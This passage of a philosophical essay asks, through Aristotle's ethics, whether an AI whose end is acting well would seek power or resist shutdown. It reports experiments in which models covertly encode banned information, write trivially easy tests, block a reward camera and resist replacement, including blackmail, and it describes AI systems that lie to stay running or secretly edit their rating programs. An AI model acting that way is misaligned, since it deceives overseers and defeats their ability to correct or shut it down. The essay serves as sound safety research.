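The paper therefore does not show that outcome-seeking agents will let people change their goals. Southan describes its target as narrow and allows that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons, including moral ones. For example, an agent that believes murder is wrong may have a reason not to turn itself into something that will later commit murder, and this reason does not depend on whether stable goals are useful.

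The moral reason is the one most likely to move an agent whose end is acting well. Aristotle remarks in Book IX that nobody would choose to possess the whole world if he first had to become someone else. Suppose someone offers the borrower a pill that will make her a cheerful liar by next week, when her next payment is due. She can refuse without counting the honest acts she would lose, because her lender is relying on her and taking the pill would let him down now. If her family planned to slip the pill into her food, she would have the same reason to object and to warn the lender. But honouring honesty would not allow her to deceive her family to stay honest.

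## Whether acting well requires resources and power

Acting well often takes money, friends or influence, so an agent whose ultimate end is acting well will want some of the things that an outcome-seeking agent wants. An honest borrower, for example, still needs money to make the payment due this month, so she has a reason to earn some even if she does not care how many honest payments she makes in her life. Whether wanting these things makes an agent dangerous depends on how much of them it needs and what it will do to get them.

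### The equipment for acting well

In Book I, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that happiness requires external goods as well as virtue, because it is impossible, or at least difficult, to do noble things without equipment. In many noble actions, he says, people use friends, wealth and political power as instruments. He adds that lacking other things, such as good birth, good children and good looks, mars a person's happiness.

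In Book X, Aristotle specifies what particular virtues require. A generous person needs money to give away, and a just person needs it to meet his obligations. A brave person needs power, and a self-controlled person needs opportunities to show self-control. Good intentions are not enough, partly because nobody can see them and unjust people pretend to have them. Aristotle adds that the greater and nobler the act, the more resources it requires. Since he also thinks a good person would prefer one great act to many trivial ones, this seems to give good people a reason to want a great deal of wealth and power.

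Contemplation requires much less than acting well does. A just man needs other people to treat justly, but a wise man can contemplate by himself, and the wiser he is, the better he can do it. Possessions may even get in his way. He still needs food and health because he is human, and he needs a little more because he lives among other people and will choose to act well towards them.

Aristotle then argues that anyone can act nobly with moderate resources, without being "king of land and sea". His evidence is that private citizens seem to act decently at least as often as people in power do. He also cites the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who thought that people with moderate property had done the finest deeds.

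Aristotle argues in *Politics* VII.1 that external goods, like tools, have a limit, beyond which more of them will harm their owner or do nothing for him. Later in the same book he applies this to ships and cities. He says that a ship a hand's span long would not be a ship, and neither would one a quarter of a mile long. A city needs enough people to support a good life, but few enough for the citizens to know each other's characters, since they have to judge lawsuits and choose people for office on merit.

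These limits depend on the work the tool has to do, so they can change. Shipyards now build container ships about a quarter of a mile long because engines can drive them and ports can unload them. Rivals can also change a limit. Aristotle recommends a moderate fleet that makes the city formidable to some of its neighbours, and a larger one if the city means to lead in politics. If ten warships keep a city safe while its neighbour has ten, the city may need twenty when the neighbour builds twenty, even if neither wants to rule the other. An agent that wanted only enough power to act well in safety could end up in the same kind of race.

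### Why the bare minimum may not be enough

Scholars disagree about why Aristotle thinks happiness needs so many external goods. Brown's *Wishing for fortune, choosing activity* argues that happiness needs them only because virtuous activity does, and that this need is partly psychological. But people can act virtuously in terrible conditions, and their virtue often seems most impressive then. Hirji's *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics* (2020) takes this as the central puzzle.

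One answer, which Hirji attributes to John Cooper, is that people in such conditions can exercise virtue, but not fully, because each virtue has its normal circumstances. In Cooper's example, an unattractive man has fewer sexual opportunities and so fewer occasions for temperance. Hirji replies that a political prisoner under torture has more occasions for courage than a citizen in peacetime. Cooper has therefore not explained why good fortune should help in general.

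Hirji focuses instead on the value of an action's aim. In *Politics* VII.13, Aristotle says that just punishments come from virtue but are noble only because they are necessary, since it would be better if nobody needed them. On Hirji's reading, people exercise virtue completely only when they aim at something good without qualification, not merely better than the alternatives. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save the crew chooses rightly, but destroying cargo is not good in itself. People who are short of money, friends or health often face similar choices. If the borrower can't both repay her loan and feed her children, she may choose as well as anyone could and still have good reason to want more money.

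If Hirji is right, an agent that wants to act well has a reason to avoid situations where every option is bad, and so a reason to want more than the bare means of doing its duty. This reason also has a limit. Once the borrower can afford both the payment and the food, a fortune would not improve that choice. But Hirji leaves open whether an action must achieve its end, rather than only aim at it, to count as the complete exercise of virtue. If it must, any resource that makes success slightly more likely helps the agent to act well, and the agent might keep gathering resources, like the agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

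### The argument for supreme power

In *Politics* VII.3, Aristotle considers an argument that would remove the limit on power. He begins with two groups who agree that the life of virtue is best but disagree about how to live it. One group avoids political office and thinks that a free man's life is better than a statesman's. The other thinks that the statesman's life is best, because a person who does nothing cannot do well. Aristotle agrees with the first group that there is nothing grand about giving orders to slaves, though he thinks ruling free people is very different. He agrees with the second that happiness is an activity.

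Aristotle says that someone might accept all this and still think supreme power is the best thing of all, because those who have it can perform the greatest number of noble acts. On this view, a man able to rule should never give up power to his neighbour, and should take his neighbour's away. Fathers should disregard their sons, sons their fathers, and friends each other, because the best thing is the most worth choosing, and acting well is the best thing.

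This imagined opponent's ultimate end is acting well, not wealth, pleasure or fame, yet he reaches the same conclusion Omohundro drew about a chess robot. He reasons like the agent that deceived its operators to gain more days of good action, except that he wants to fit more good action into each day.

Aristotle replies that this view might be partly true if robbers and plunderers attained the highest good, but they do not. A ruler can act nobly only if he is as superior to his subjects as Aristotle thinks a husband is to his wife, a father to his children or a master to his slaves. No later success can therefore make up for what a lawbreaker has already lost by departing from virtue. Among equals, it is noble and just to share alike. Giving them unequal shares is contrary to nature, and nothing contrary to nature is good.

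Suppose a general rates seizing a city at −10 and expects it to let him perform a thousand noble acts worth 1 each, for a net total of 990. On one reading of Aristotle's reply, the total is irrelevant because seizing the city is unjust, and nothing the general does later will change that. The clerk who honoured honesty reasoned the same way when she refused to lie to the inspector. But this argument will not persuade a man who is willing to act badly once so that he can act well a thousand times.

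Aristotle also seems to make the stronger claim that the usurper's later acts are not noble, because in performing them he is ruling people he has no right to rule. If he gives a poor family some land, he had no right to give it. The thousand acts are then worth nothing and the total is −10, so even a man who wanted to perform as many noble acts as possible would leave the city alone. The order of the passage supports this reading, since Aristotle first says when a ruler's acts can be noble and then infers that the lawbreaker cannot recover his loss.

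The stronger claim is not true of everything a usurper does. If he dives into a river to save a child, the rescue is noble, but he did not need to be a ruler to do it. The acts that require power are the ones in which he uses it, and these are the acts that Aristotle's point affects. A harder case is a usurper who drains a marsh, ending a fever that killed hundreds of people a year. He had no right to order the work, but it is hard to believe that the lives it saved count for nothing. A man who cared mainly about those lives, and little about whether his own acts were noble, would still have a reason to seize the city.

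### Power without robbery

In his reply, Aristotle assumes that seizing power is unjust. This is fair against an opponent who has agreed that the life of virtue is best, because justice is one of the virtues. But the opponent could answer that a seizure that leads to so much good is not unjust. Aristotle would then need an independent reason to call it unjust, and he offers one in the previous chapter. Nobody expects a doctor to coerce patients or a pilot to coerce passengers, so skill in ruling does not seem to give anyone the right to rule by force.

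The exception at the end of Aristotle's reply is more worrying. He says that if one person is superior both in virtue and in the ability to do the best things, everyone else ought to follow and obey that person. His remarks about wives and slaves show how badly people can misjudge superiority. Roochnik (2008), in *Aristotle's Defense of the Theoretical Life*, argues that most slaves in actual Greek cities were not natural slaves by Aristotle's own standard, since a natural slave has to benefit from his master and feel some affection for him. Even so, an agent that was far more capable than everyone else, and wrongly believed it was also more virtuous, could decide that the exception applied to it.

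Aristotle says that the superior person must have virtue as well as ability. He also says that others should obey such a person, which is different from saying that the person may force them to. In *Politics* V.1, he remarks that people of outstanding virtue are the least inclined to rebel, which is reassuring about their character, but he concedes that they would have the best justification for doing so.

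The reply also allows for power that people gain without doing wrong. A woman may inherit a shipping company or win an election, and she has a reason to stand for election if she could do more good in office. The principle that equals should share alike limits what she may do afterwards. If she used a series of legal devices to stay in office for life, she would be taking more than her share, even though she had not seized power.

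The objection to power that everyone is glad to hand over is less clear. Suppose a town asks an AI system to run its waterworks, then its hospitals and finally its courts, and the system does each job well. It may then have as much control as a conqueror without having robbed anyone. Aristotle says in *Politics* VII.2 that the best form of government is one under which anyone can act best and live happily. This gives the system a reason to decline some of the jobs, since citizens who leave every public decision to a machine have fewer opportunities to act well themselves.

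At the end of VII.3, Aristotle also questions whether the best activity needs power. He says an active life need not involve other people, and thinking for its own sake is more truly active than thinking for the sake of results. Otherwise, he argues, god and the universe would be imperfect, because they do nothing outside themselves. Roochnik reads Book VII as a defence of this contemplative life. He argues that if the political life were best, a city would have no higher aim than its own expansion, and Aristotle would have to admire warlike states such as Sparta. This does not seem to follow, because a city could aim to treat its citizens justly without seeking to expand. But someone devoted to contemplation has less use for an empire than a statesman does.

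In Aristotle's account, contemplation needs fewer resources than any other activity, but this may not be true for machines. A geometer cannot add a second brain to his own, whereas an AI system devoted to mathematics might be able to tackle harder problems with every computer it acquired. For such a system, contemplation could require more resources than any other activity.

### Making as a part of acting well

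An agent whose ultimate end is acting well also needs resources because it makes things. The woman who builds a house for a friend needs timber, tools and dry weather, and halfway through she has the same incentive to finish as any other builder. But her reasons for building limit what she will do. She will not steal the timber from another neighbour, and if her friend decides to move abroad, she no longer has a reason to finish the house for him.

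An online discussion in April 2025 concerned AI systems with a similar structure. Designers who tried to build a system that maximizes human flourishing might accidentally build one that maximizes something slightly different, and the best way to maximize that might be to take over the world. If they instead tried to build a loyal friend and got its character slightly wrong, the result would be what the person who opened the discussion called a "schmoyal schmend", and taking over the world is not obviously the best way to be one.

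Such a system could still plan for results. To be a good friend, it might organize a birthday party, which means booking a room, ordering a cake and getting the guests there on time. It would plan all this as an outcome-seeking agent would, but as part of a larger effort to be a good friend.

One participant objected that this description hides most of the difficulty. If designers knew how to keep a powerful planner serving something else, they could probably use the same method to keep it serving people. Even if the planner stays subordinate, its incentives depend on its tasks. Planning a party is fairly easy and has a clear end. But people will want advanced systems to do very hard things, such as preventing other AI systems from taking over. When a better plan can always improve the result, gaining power is often the best plan.

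The person who opened the discussion replied that serving a virtue might limit which plans the system considers. The objector answered that the same is true of every subordinate goal, virtuous or not. For example, someone who wants milk for breakfast will not burn down the kitchen to get it.

The objector is right that every subordinate goal has limits, but the limits differ. The man avoids burning the kitchen because a fire would spoil his breakfast. If he could steal the milk without spoiling breakfast, his goal gives him no reason to pay. A good friend planning a party will pay for the cake even if she could steal it unnoticed and the party would go just as well. The difficulty of the task also matters less to her than the objector suggests. If her friend has a rare disease and she sets out to find a cure, another laboratory would always help, but she still has to get it honestly.

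An agent's restraint has to extend to each part of its work. In The Gradient, Grietzer imagines a government that sets up a secret police force to kill opponents of democracy, and increases its funding whenever it convincingly reports finding one. This gives the force a reason to keep finding opponents, and it could distort the government's efforts to promote democracy. Grietzer thinks a quality such as honesty can prevent this because it applies at every level. A planner working for an honest agent should plan honestly, and so should any smaller planner it uses.

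Another participant argued that power would make an agent better able to exercise any virtue. For example, an agent that wanted to be an equal partner with everyone could acquire enormous power and enforce equality. The reply was that the agent is supposed to do the virtuous thing, not maximize virtue. This is close to Pettit's distinction between honouring a value and promoting it. The example is also flawed because an agent with the power to enforce equality on everyone is not their equal.

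Loyalty does not rule out domination so clearly. A man who took over a country to keep his friend safe would be very unjust, but he might not be disloyal. So an agent with only one virtue could be dangerous even if it never tried to maximize anything. Acting well in Aristotle's sense is safer because it depends on everything that matters in the situation, including the effects on the rest of the country.

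### Which acts belong to the activity

The AI mathematician in The Gradient was supposed to promote mathematics only by doing it. This restriction is useful only if we can tell what counts as doing mathematics. That is hard because opening a programming console and harvesting the Earth for computing power both provide something the next calculation needs.

Grietzer's rule of adding a present score to a future score can fail if the line is drawn in the wrong place. Under the rule, an honest proof scored 9 + 1 = 10 and seizing other people's computers scored 1 + 2 = 3. But the system might regard the seizure as the first stage of a very large and elegant computation, as a human mathematician might regard fetching more paper, and so give it a present score of 8.5 instead of 1. The seizure then scores 8.5 + 2 = 10.5 and beats the honest proof.

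With these future scores, the seizure wins whenever its present score is above 8. The limit on the future score cannot prevent this, because the mistake is in the present score.

Grietzer thinks the boundary is difficult to draw but real. An individual's mathematical work may be unified enough for us to distinguish its own development from outside help. For example, a mathematician's work develops when she masters a new technique, whereas an office that someone builds for her is outside help.

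He calls the work of providing for an activity a support practice. Other examples are operating on an injured athlete, coaching, raising money and couples therapy. Each has its own standards, including standards for how to treat the people it serves. A therapist, for example, might help a couple talk to each other but should not decide for them whether to stay together. If getting computers is a support practice, we can judge how the mathematician gets them by that practice's own standards, so applying for a grant may be a good way and seizing them a terrible one, whatever theorems result.

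Some activities can also provide much of their own support. Grietzer imagines a person who wants to be a great stage actor. This person could first become President of the United States, since the best directors would then be eager to help, or could join a regional theatre and act well enough that better directors offer work. The second route produces skill and a reputation, which are less useful than the presidency for other purposes but very useful for acting.

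He makes this a condition for training an AI system to promote a quality by acting with that quality. If acting well means passing up more general kinds of power, some good acts must usually make up for this by creating the means for further good acts. The condition seems plausible for mathematics, where a good proof can attract students and funding. It is less plausible for nursing, since a nurse may care superbly for dying patients and gain nothing that would pay for another bed.

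### Virtues that apply everywhere

Support practices do not solve the whole problem, because people can support one activity at the expense of everything else. Grietzer gives the example of an AI marriage therapist on Mars that treats its clients exactly as a good therapist should and harvests the Earth for computing power to treat them better. One could try to avoid this by giving the system the job of supporting human flourishing as a whole, but Grietzer doubts that we understand any such job directly, since we understand flourishing mainly as many activities going well together.

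His solution is to add virtues that aren't tied to any one activity, such as honesty, kindness and respect for other people. These virtues keep different activities from damaging one another. The therapist on Mars fails because the way it gets computers is neither kind nor peaceful, even if it is good for the marriage.

Which act scores higher can depend on how the system combines these virtues. Suppose the mathematical system gives each act a present score by averaging its ratings for twenty qualities, one of which is respect for other people. The honest proof gets 9 for every quality, so its total is still 9 + 1 = 10. The seizure gets 8.5 for nineteen qualities and 0.5 for respect, which average 8.1, so it scores higher with a total of 8.1 + 2 = 10.1. If the present score is the lowest rating instead, the seizure's total falls to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, while the honest proof's remains 10.

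Aristotle's view is closer to using the lowest rating. In Book II of the *Ethics*, he says that people can go wrong in many ways but get things right in only one. He adds that some acts, including theft and murder, have no right time or manner, because doing them at all is wrong. Someone who steals computers to prove a beautiful theorem therefore acts badly, even if they carry out the theft carefully and efficiently.

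But these virtues do not settle every question about resources. They rule out stealing the computers, but two honest mathematicians may both want the only computer in the building. Grietzer considers the fair allocation of scarce resources among different activities part of the basic problem, and his best answer is that people should allocate them carefully, respectfully and accountably. This is sensible advice, but people who follow it may still disagree about who should have the computer.

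### How far the needs extend

An agent that acts well may therefore have needs with a definite limit. It may also have needs with no limit, but these are much less dangerous if the agent will meet them only in certain ways.

| Extent of the need | Example | What limits the agent | What it does if someone refuses to give it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A borrower needs money for this month's payment | The task, since extra money would not make the payment more honest | Nothing, if she already has enough |
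| Unbounded | An agent wants to cure as many patients as it can by any means | Only what it is able to take | Takes more if it can |
| Unbounded in amount, but limited in how the agent may meet it | A doctor in an epidemic could always use more medicine but will not steal it | Other people's rights and decisions | Asks elsewhere, or treats fewer patients |

Most of Aristotle's examples resemble the borrower's case, as does a single task such as building a friend's house. His opponent in *Politics* VII.3 treats acting well as an unlimited need. Accepting Aristotle's reply would make this opponent more like the doctor, who may want to do more good than she can but will not rob anyone to do it.

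The doctor still has an incentive to acquire resources, because as long as her patients need medicine, she has a reason to look for honest ways of getting it. A human doctor soon runs out of people to ask, but an AI system that could write thousands of persuasive appeals an hour might obtain most of a country's medicine without lying or taking anything that wasn't offered. Before sending any appeals, it would need to consider who else needs the medicine.

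## Whether a machine could be this kind of agent

In *Politics* I.4, Aristotle imagines tools that work by themselves. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, he says, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He then distinguishes tools for making from tools for doing. A shuttle is a tool for making because using it produces cloth. A bed is a tool for doing because people get nothing from it except its use. Aristotle says life is doing, not making, so he classes the slave, who helps the master live, as a tool for doing.

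Aristotle is defending slavery here, and slavery is a grave injustice. He claims that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason without having it themselves, and that slavery is good for them. He also mentions opponents who rightly held that slavery existed only by law and was unjust. An enslaved cook had her own life, perhaps with children to raise and friends to be loyal to, and her owner treated that life as his property.

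Aristotle classifies a tool by what its owner uses it for. A bed helps a person rest but does not rest, so a tool can serve someone's *praxis* without engaging in any. A robot that helped a family give a dinner party would be a tool for *praxis*, even if it chose its acts solely to make the party a success. An enslaved cook could act well or badly, even though her owner counted her as a tool. We therefore cannot infer how a machine chooses from what it is used for.

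### The objection that machines can only make

*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) argues that what machines do is always making (poiesis). It cites the same chapter of the *Politics* and classes computers as tools of production. The chapter supports this only weakly, because a bed is also a lifeless artefact and Aristotle calls it a tool for doing. A robot that keeps an old man company is more like the bed than the shuttle, which is Aristotle's example of a tool for making.

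Their main argument concerns voluntary action, which begins in an agent who knows what he or she is doing. They hold that a machine has no will and that people set its goal, so it can choose only the means. A cash machine, for example, hands out the right amount because someone programmed it to, not because it cares about honesty. They also think that only living human beings have reason and free will.

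The cash machine does not honour honesty. But an end from outside can still become an agent's own. Aristotle thinks that people become just by doing just things, usually at first because parents or laws direct them. A borrower whose mother taught her to repay debts can still repay this one because she owes the money. Sison and Redín could answer that upbringing shapes desires a child already has, whereas a machine has none. This may be a good reason not to praise or blame the machine, but it does not settle what incentives the machine has.

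Fourie argues that instrumental incentives come from the ends people impose on AI systems, and compares such a system to a bed. A carpenter makes wood into a place to sleep, an end the wood doesn't have by itself, and the bed must then be stable and roughly flat. Developers, companies and users similarly give ends to an AI system, and these may conflict. If the system's training rewards planning far ahead and it then works where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to succeed, even though nobody asked it to.

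These requirements depend on the end, however. A bed, unlike a boat, does not have to keep out water. A system whose end was to answer today's questions honestly would not need a supply of computers next year. Fourie himself suggests shortening the period over which systems plan, to reduce their need to preserve themselves and acquire resources. His account therefore allows that a different kind of imposed end could produce much weaker incentives.

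A more troubling objection concerns judgment. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could learn from examples to behave as well as a nice teenager, but they deny that it could have practical wisdom, which includes knowing when to break a rule.

One example is a man who has promised to water his colleague's geraniums every day. He then gets the chance to hear Primus, a band he has wanted to hear all his life, but he would have to stay away overnight. A wise adult might forgive him for going, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. Trainers could use one set of examples to teach a machine to keep promises and another to teach it to value rare opportunities, but it would still have to determine which matters more here. If they added a third set to settle this, it would have to determine when those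 examples applied.

The regress is a serious problem for a machine that looks up one rule after another. It is less clearly a problem for a neural network, which can learn to respond to a whole situation without consulting a further rule. People can't keep consulting rules forever either, and Aristotle says that their judgment comes from experience of particular cases. Groff and Symons would reply that the network is only generalizing from its training and that wisdom is not generalization. Even if they are right about wisdom, we would still not know how often the network would judge badly.

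### Structure without life or responsibility

Even if machines are neither alive nor responsible, we can still ask how they choose. A chess program may give up its queen to win a game, and its goal explains the move whether or not the program deserves credit. In the model of switch-off, the agent's incentives depended on whether it valued final states, sequences of acts or only the present act. If one lifeless program can choose acts for their outcomes, another could choose them by how good each act is now, including its foreseeable effects on other people. The second program would have no incentive to prolong its own activity, even if it did not count as a moral agent.

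Sison and Redín deny that two things are equivalent just because they perform the same function, since how they perform it also matters. This functional reply is consistent with that point. For example, two robots that play identical chess may still differ in whether they have a reason to resist being switched off.

There is also some evidence that a model's internal organization affects its conduct, whether or not the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altering the model's internal representations of emotion concepts changed how often it cheated on tasks, blackmailed people or flattered them.

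The functional reply does not answer the objection about judgment. Grietzer's rule, for instance, depends on sensible ratings, and a system with the right structure but poor judgment might rate taking over a hospital's computers as an act of kindness. Groff and Symons warn that anyone worried about a superintelligence should not be reassured by the thought that it would have a teenager's moral judgment.

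Zare argues that a machine would need three things to have a character of its own: something like a body to regulate, so that things could go well or badly for it; a continuous history; and a model of itself that tied this history to lasting values. A machine could have all three and still be vicious. The first requirement complicates the argument about incentives, because a machine with something like a body to regulate also has something to protect. A machine without such stakes might be less like Aristotle's good person and, for that reason, easier to switch off.

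### Whether training could produce the structure

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different acts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring acts more likely. In an appendix to his essay in The Gradient, Grietzer considers using this method to teach a quality such as honesty. A rating program, probably itself a language model, would score each act for honesty, and the total reward would have an upper limit. He thinks four conditions would have to hold.

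1. The system must be able to extend the quality to new cases. For instance, rewarding honest answers about medicine should also make it more honest about money.
2. Good acts must usually help to provide the means for further good acts, as good performances in a regional theatre do for an actor.
3. The system must be able to become more capable without losing the quality. A ruthless engineering manager may be the most effective kind, but a nice one can keep improving by learning more ways to manage people nicely.
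4. The trained system must provide the basis for a new rating program that human experts consider better than the old one, and people must be able to repeat this process.

The third condition may not be enough in a competitive market. The nice manager could improve every year and never catch up with the ruthless one, so a company that cared only about output would still choose the ruthless one. The fourth condition partly answers the worry about judgment, since the ratings could reflect better judgment with each round. But it relies on experts who can recognize the improvement, and a system could learn to share their blind spots.

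Grietzer also gives a reason to think that training might favour agents of this kind. When a system succeeds by being honest, its success reinforces honesty, but if it succeeds by lying today so that it can be honest for longer, its success reinforces lying. An agent that lies to promote honesty may therefore gradually lose its own honesty.

But the same rewards could also produce an agent that treats the reward, or a tally of its good acts, as a product. In MacIntyre's example, a child at first plays chess only for sweets, though someone watching an ordinary game might think the child loves chess. Likewise, a system rewarded for honest answers could learn to value answering honestly, getting the reward, or increasing its tally of honest answers. These aims lead to the same behaviour until an unusual opportunity arises.

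| What the system aims at | In an ordinary conversation | When one lie would keep it running for another year | When it could secretly edit the rating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering honestly now | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Leaves the program alone, because editing it would deceive people |
| As many honest answers as possible | Tells the truth | Lies | Edits it if this would lead to more honest answers |
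| The highest possible total rating | Tells the truth | Lies | Edits it to give itself top marks |

Limiting the total reward does not solve this problem. Suppose the total reward is S/(S + 10), where S is the sum of all the system's ratings, so the reward approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the system answers honestly today, it earns a rating of 10 and its operators switch it off, so its reward is 10/20, or 0.5. If it lies, it earns 0 today but stays on long enough to earn 90, for a reward of 90/100, or 0.9, so a system that aimed at this reward would lie. To prevent this, the limit on later acts must be tighter than the limit on the present one, as in Grietzer's rule, and the system must learn to choose that way.

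*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping separate scores for different virtues instead of combining them into a single reward. This would make it harder for great efficiency to hide a lack of respect. But a system could still treat each score as a total to increase. The paper outlines a research programme but does not test it.

However, a system need not adopt its training reward as its aim, just as the child may come to love chess itself. Trainers cannot tell from the reward alone which aim a system has learned. They have to observe it in situations where the possible aims lead to different acts.

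### Rewarding one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a training method that removes one reason for a system to act now for the sake of later rewards (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for a whole task, so a system can learn to take a step that looks harmless but makes it easier to cheat later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on the reward for that step, so the step gets no credit for rewards the system earns later. The reward for a step can include an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later on.

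In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model penalized the first for mentioning nationality.

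With ordinary training, the system learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left her very little disposable income. Switching nationalities in this way made its decisions much worse. The switch did not affect the system trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

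In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests the researchers had held back. The third experiment used a simple simulated agent that earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

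Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an agent following their rule has an incentive at each step to control its current state, reward and approval, but not its later states or rewards. This is close to the version of the switch-off model in which only the present act had value.

But an agent that aims at approval still has an incentive to control that approval, and might mislead the overseer to get it, whereas the borrower would repay her loan whatever anyone thought of her. If the overseer strongly approved of staying switched on, because a running system would be useful tomorrow, the system would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

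In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based their approval of the summary on the result. The system again learned to signal nationality. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. We judge the soldier at the pass similarly, by what he could reasonably expect when he took up his position.

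MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. It may also keep a system from discovering excellent strategies that no overseer would understand in advance. The experiments cover cheating over several steps, but not whether a system accepts being switched off or chooses an act because the act is good. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may cheat in ways its training never encouraged if developers succeed in giving it a "character".

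### Training a character

Other researchers try to give a model a character directly. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) based characters on Aristotle's good person and his natural slave. They wrote three "constitutions", or lists of principles. The Virtuous one draws on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the Subordinate one draws on Book I of the *Politics*, and the Generic one asks for a helpful and harmless assistant. A language model criticized and revised answers according to each constitution, and the researchers trained other models on the revised answers.

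They then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories, such as wanting power and wanting independence from human oversight. At every level of training, smaller models trained on the Virtuous constitution gave significantly more of the answers the researchers considered dangerous. The Subordinate models gave the fewest.

Larger models faced simulated workplace situations. In 50 of these, someone who appeared to have authority pressed the model to give up something, such as control over a process or access to computers. In 240 others, the model read staff messages about a planned change, such as replacing it with a better model. The Virtuous models resisted significantly more than the Subordinate ones. But the Subordinate models were less safe when people asked for help with something harmful, such as weapons or harassment.

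These results do not show that a system will resist correction because it has acting well as an end. The Virtuous constitution also calls for the assistant to judge every instruction for itself, resist being shaped by rewards and approval, and refuse to will its own shutdown "as an act of humiliation". Training on these principles would very likely produce some resistance by itself. The constitution also treats helping others as the "arena" for the assistant's own excellence. On Hirji's account, a soldier who thought of his city as an arena for his own excellence would not be acting bravely.

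The scoring of the 240 situations also makes the results hard to interpret. A model counted as acting against a decision whether it blackmailed a manager or only asked for the decision to be reconsidered. The clerk who honoured honesty could have asked for this without doing anything wrong. Even so, Del Pinal and colleagues usefully warn that developers could make a system harder to correct by encouraging a kind of virtue that stresses independence and self-respect.

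The Subordinate models are close to Aristotle's tool for another person's *praxis*. They are less likely to pursue ends of their own, but such a tool serves whoever uses it, including people who want to harm others.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which compares a constitution concerned with results (consequentialist) to three that are not (duty-based, virtuous and subordinate). For each constitution, the researchers trained a model on 500 samples of helpful answers and 500 of safe answers. They also trained narrower versions, whose safety samples dealt only with harassment or only with illegal acts. Even the narrow training made the models safer in other areas and led them to endorse the general outlook of their constitution.

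The models extended what they learned to cases outside their training, which is encouraging for Grietzer's first condition. But the researchers measured safe answers and professed beliefs, not attempts to avoid shutdown or gain resources. All four models also learned from the same kind of revised answers. The consequentialist model learned to talk like someone who judges acts by their results, which is different from learning, by trial and error, to bring about results.

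Training one trait can change others. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid risk also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, and that the training had only minor effects on power-seeking. The paper favours constitutions that describe who the model is, as in "I am risk-averse", over rules for particular situations. Such descriptions are closer than rules to Aristotle's idea of character, though someone can be cautious without acting well.

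Aristotle also requires a virtuous person's character to be firm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that first learned a good character and then received rewards for misbehaviour. Their new character was only partly stable under these rewards. After training that rewarded cheating, they cheated less on one test than the comparison model, gpt-oss-20b, but still learned to cheat on another. After separate training that rewarded answering some requests they should have refused, they lied little more than before. However, they gave harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics nearly as often as the comparison model did, and engaged in more motivated reasoning.

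None of these experiments isolates the structure that Aristotle gives to *praxis*. A more direct test would train two systems on the same honest acts, rewarding one for the honesty of each act by itself and the other for its total number of honest acts. Researchers could then offer both the clerk's choice, in which one lie today would prevent hundreds of their own lies later, and vary whether the lie would keep the system switched on. If both systems lied, rewarding each act separately would not have been enough to teach the first to honour honesty.
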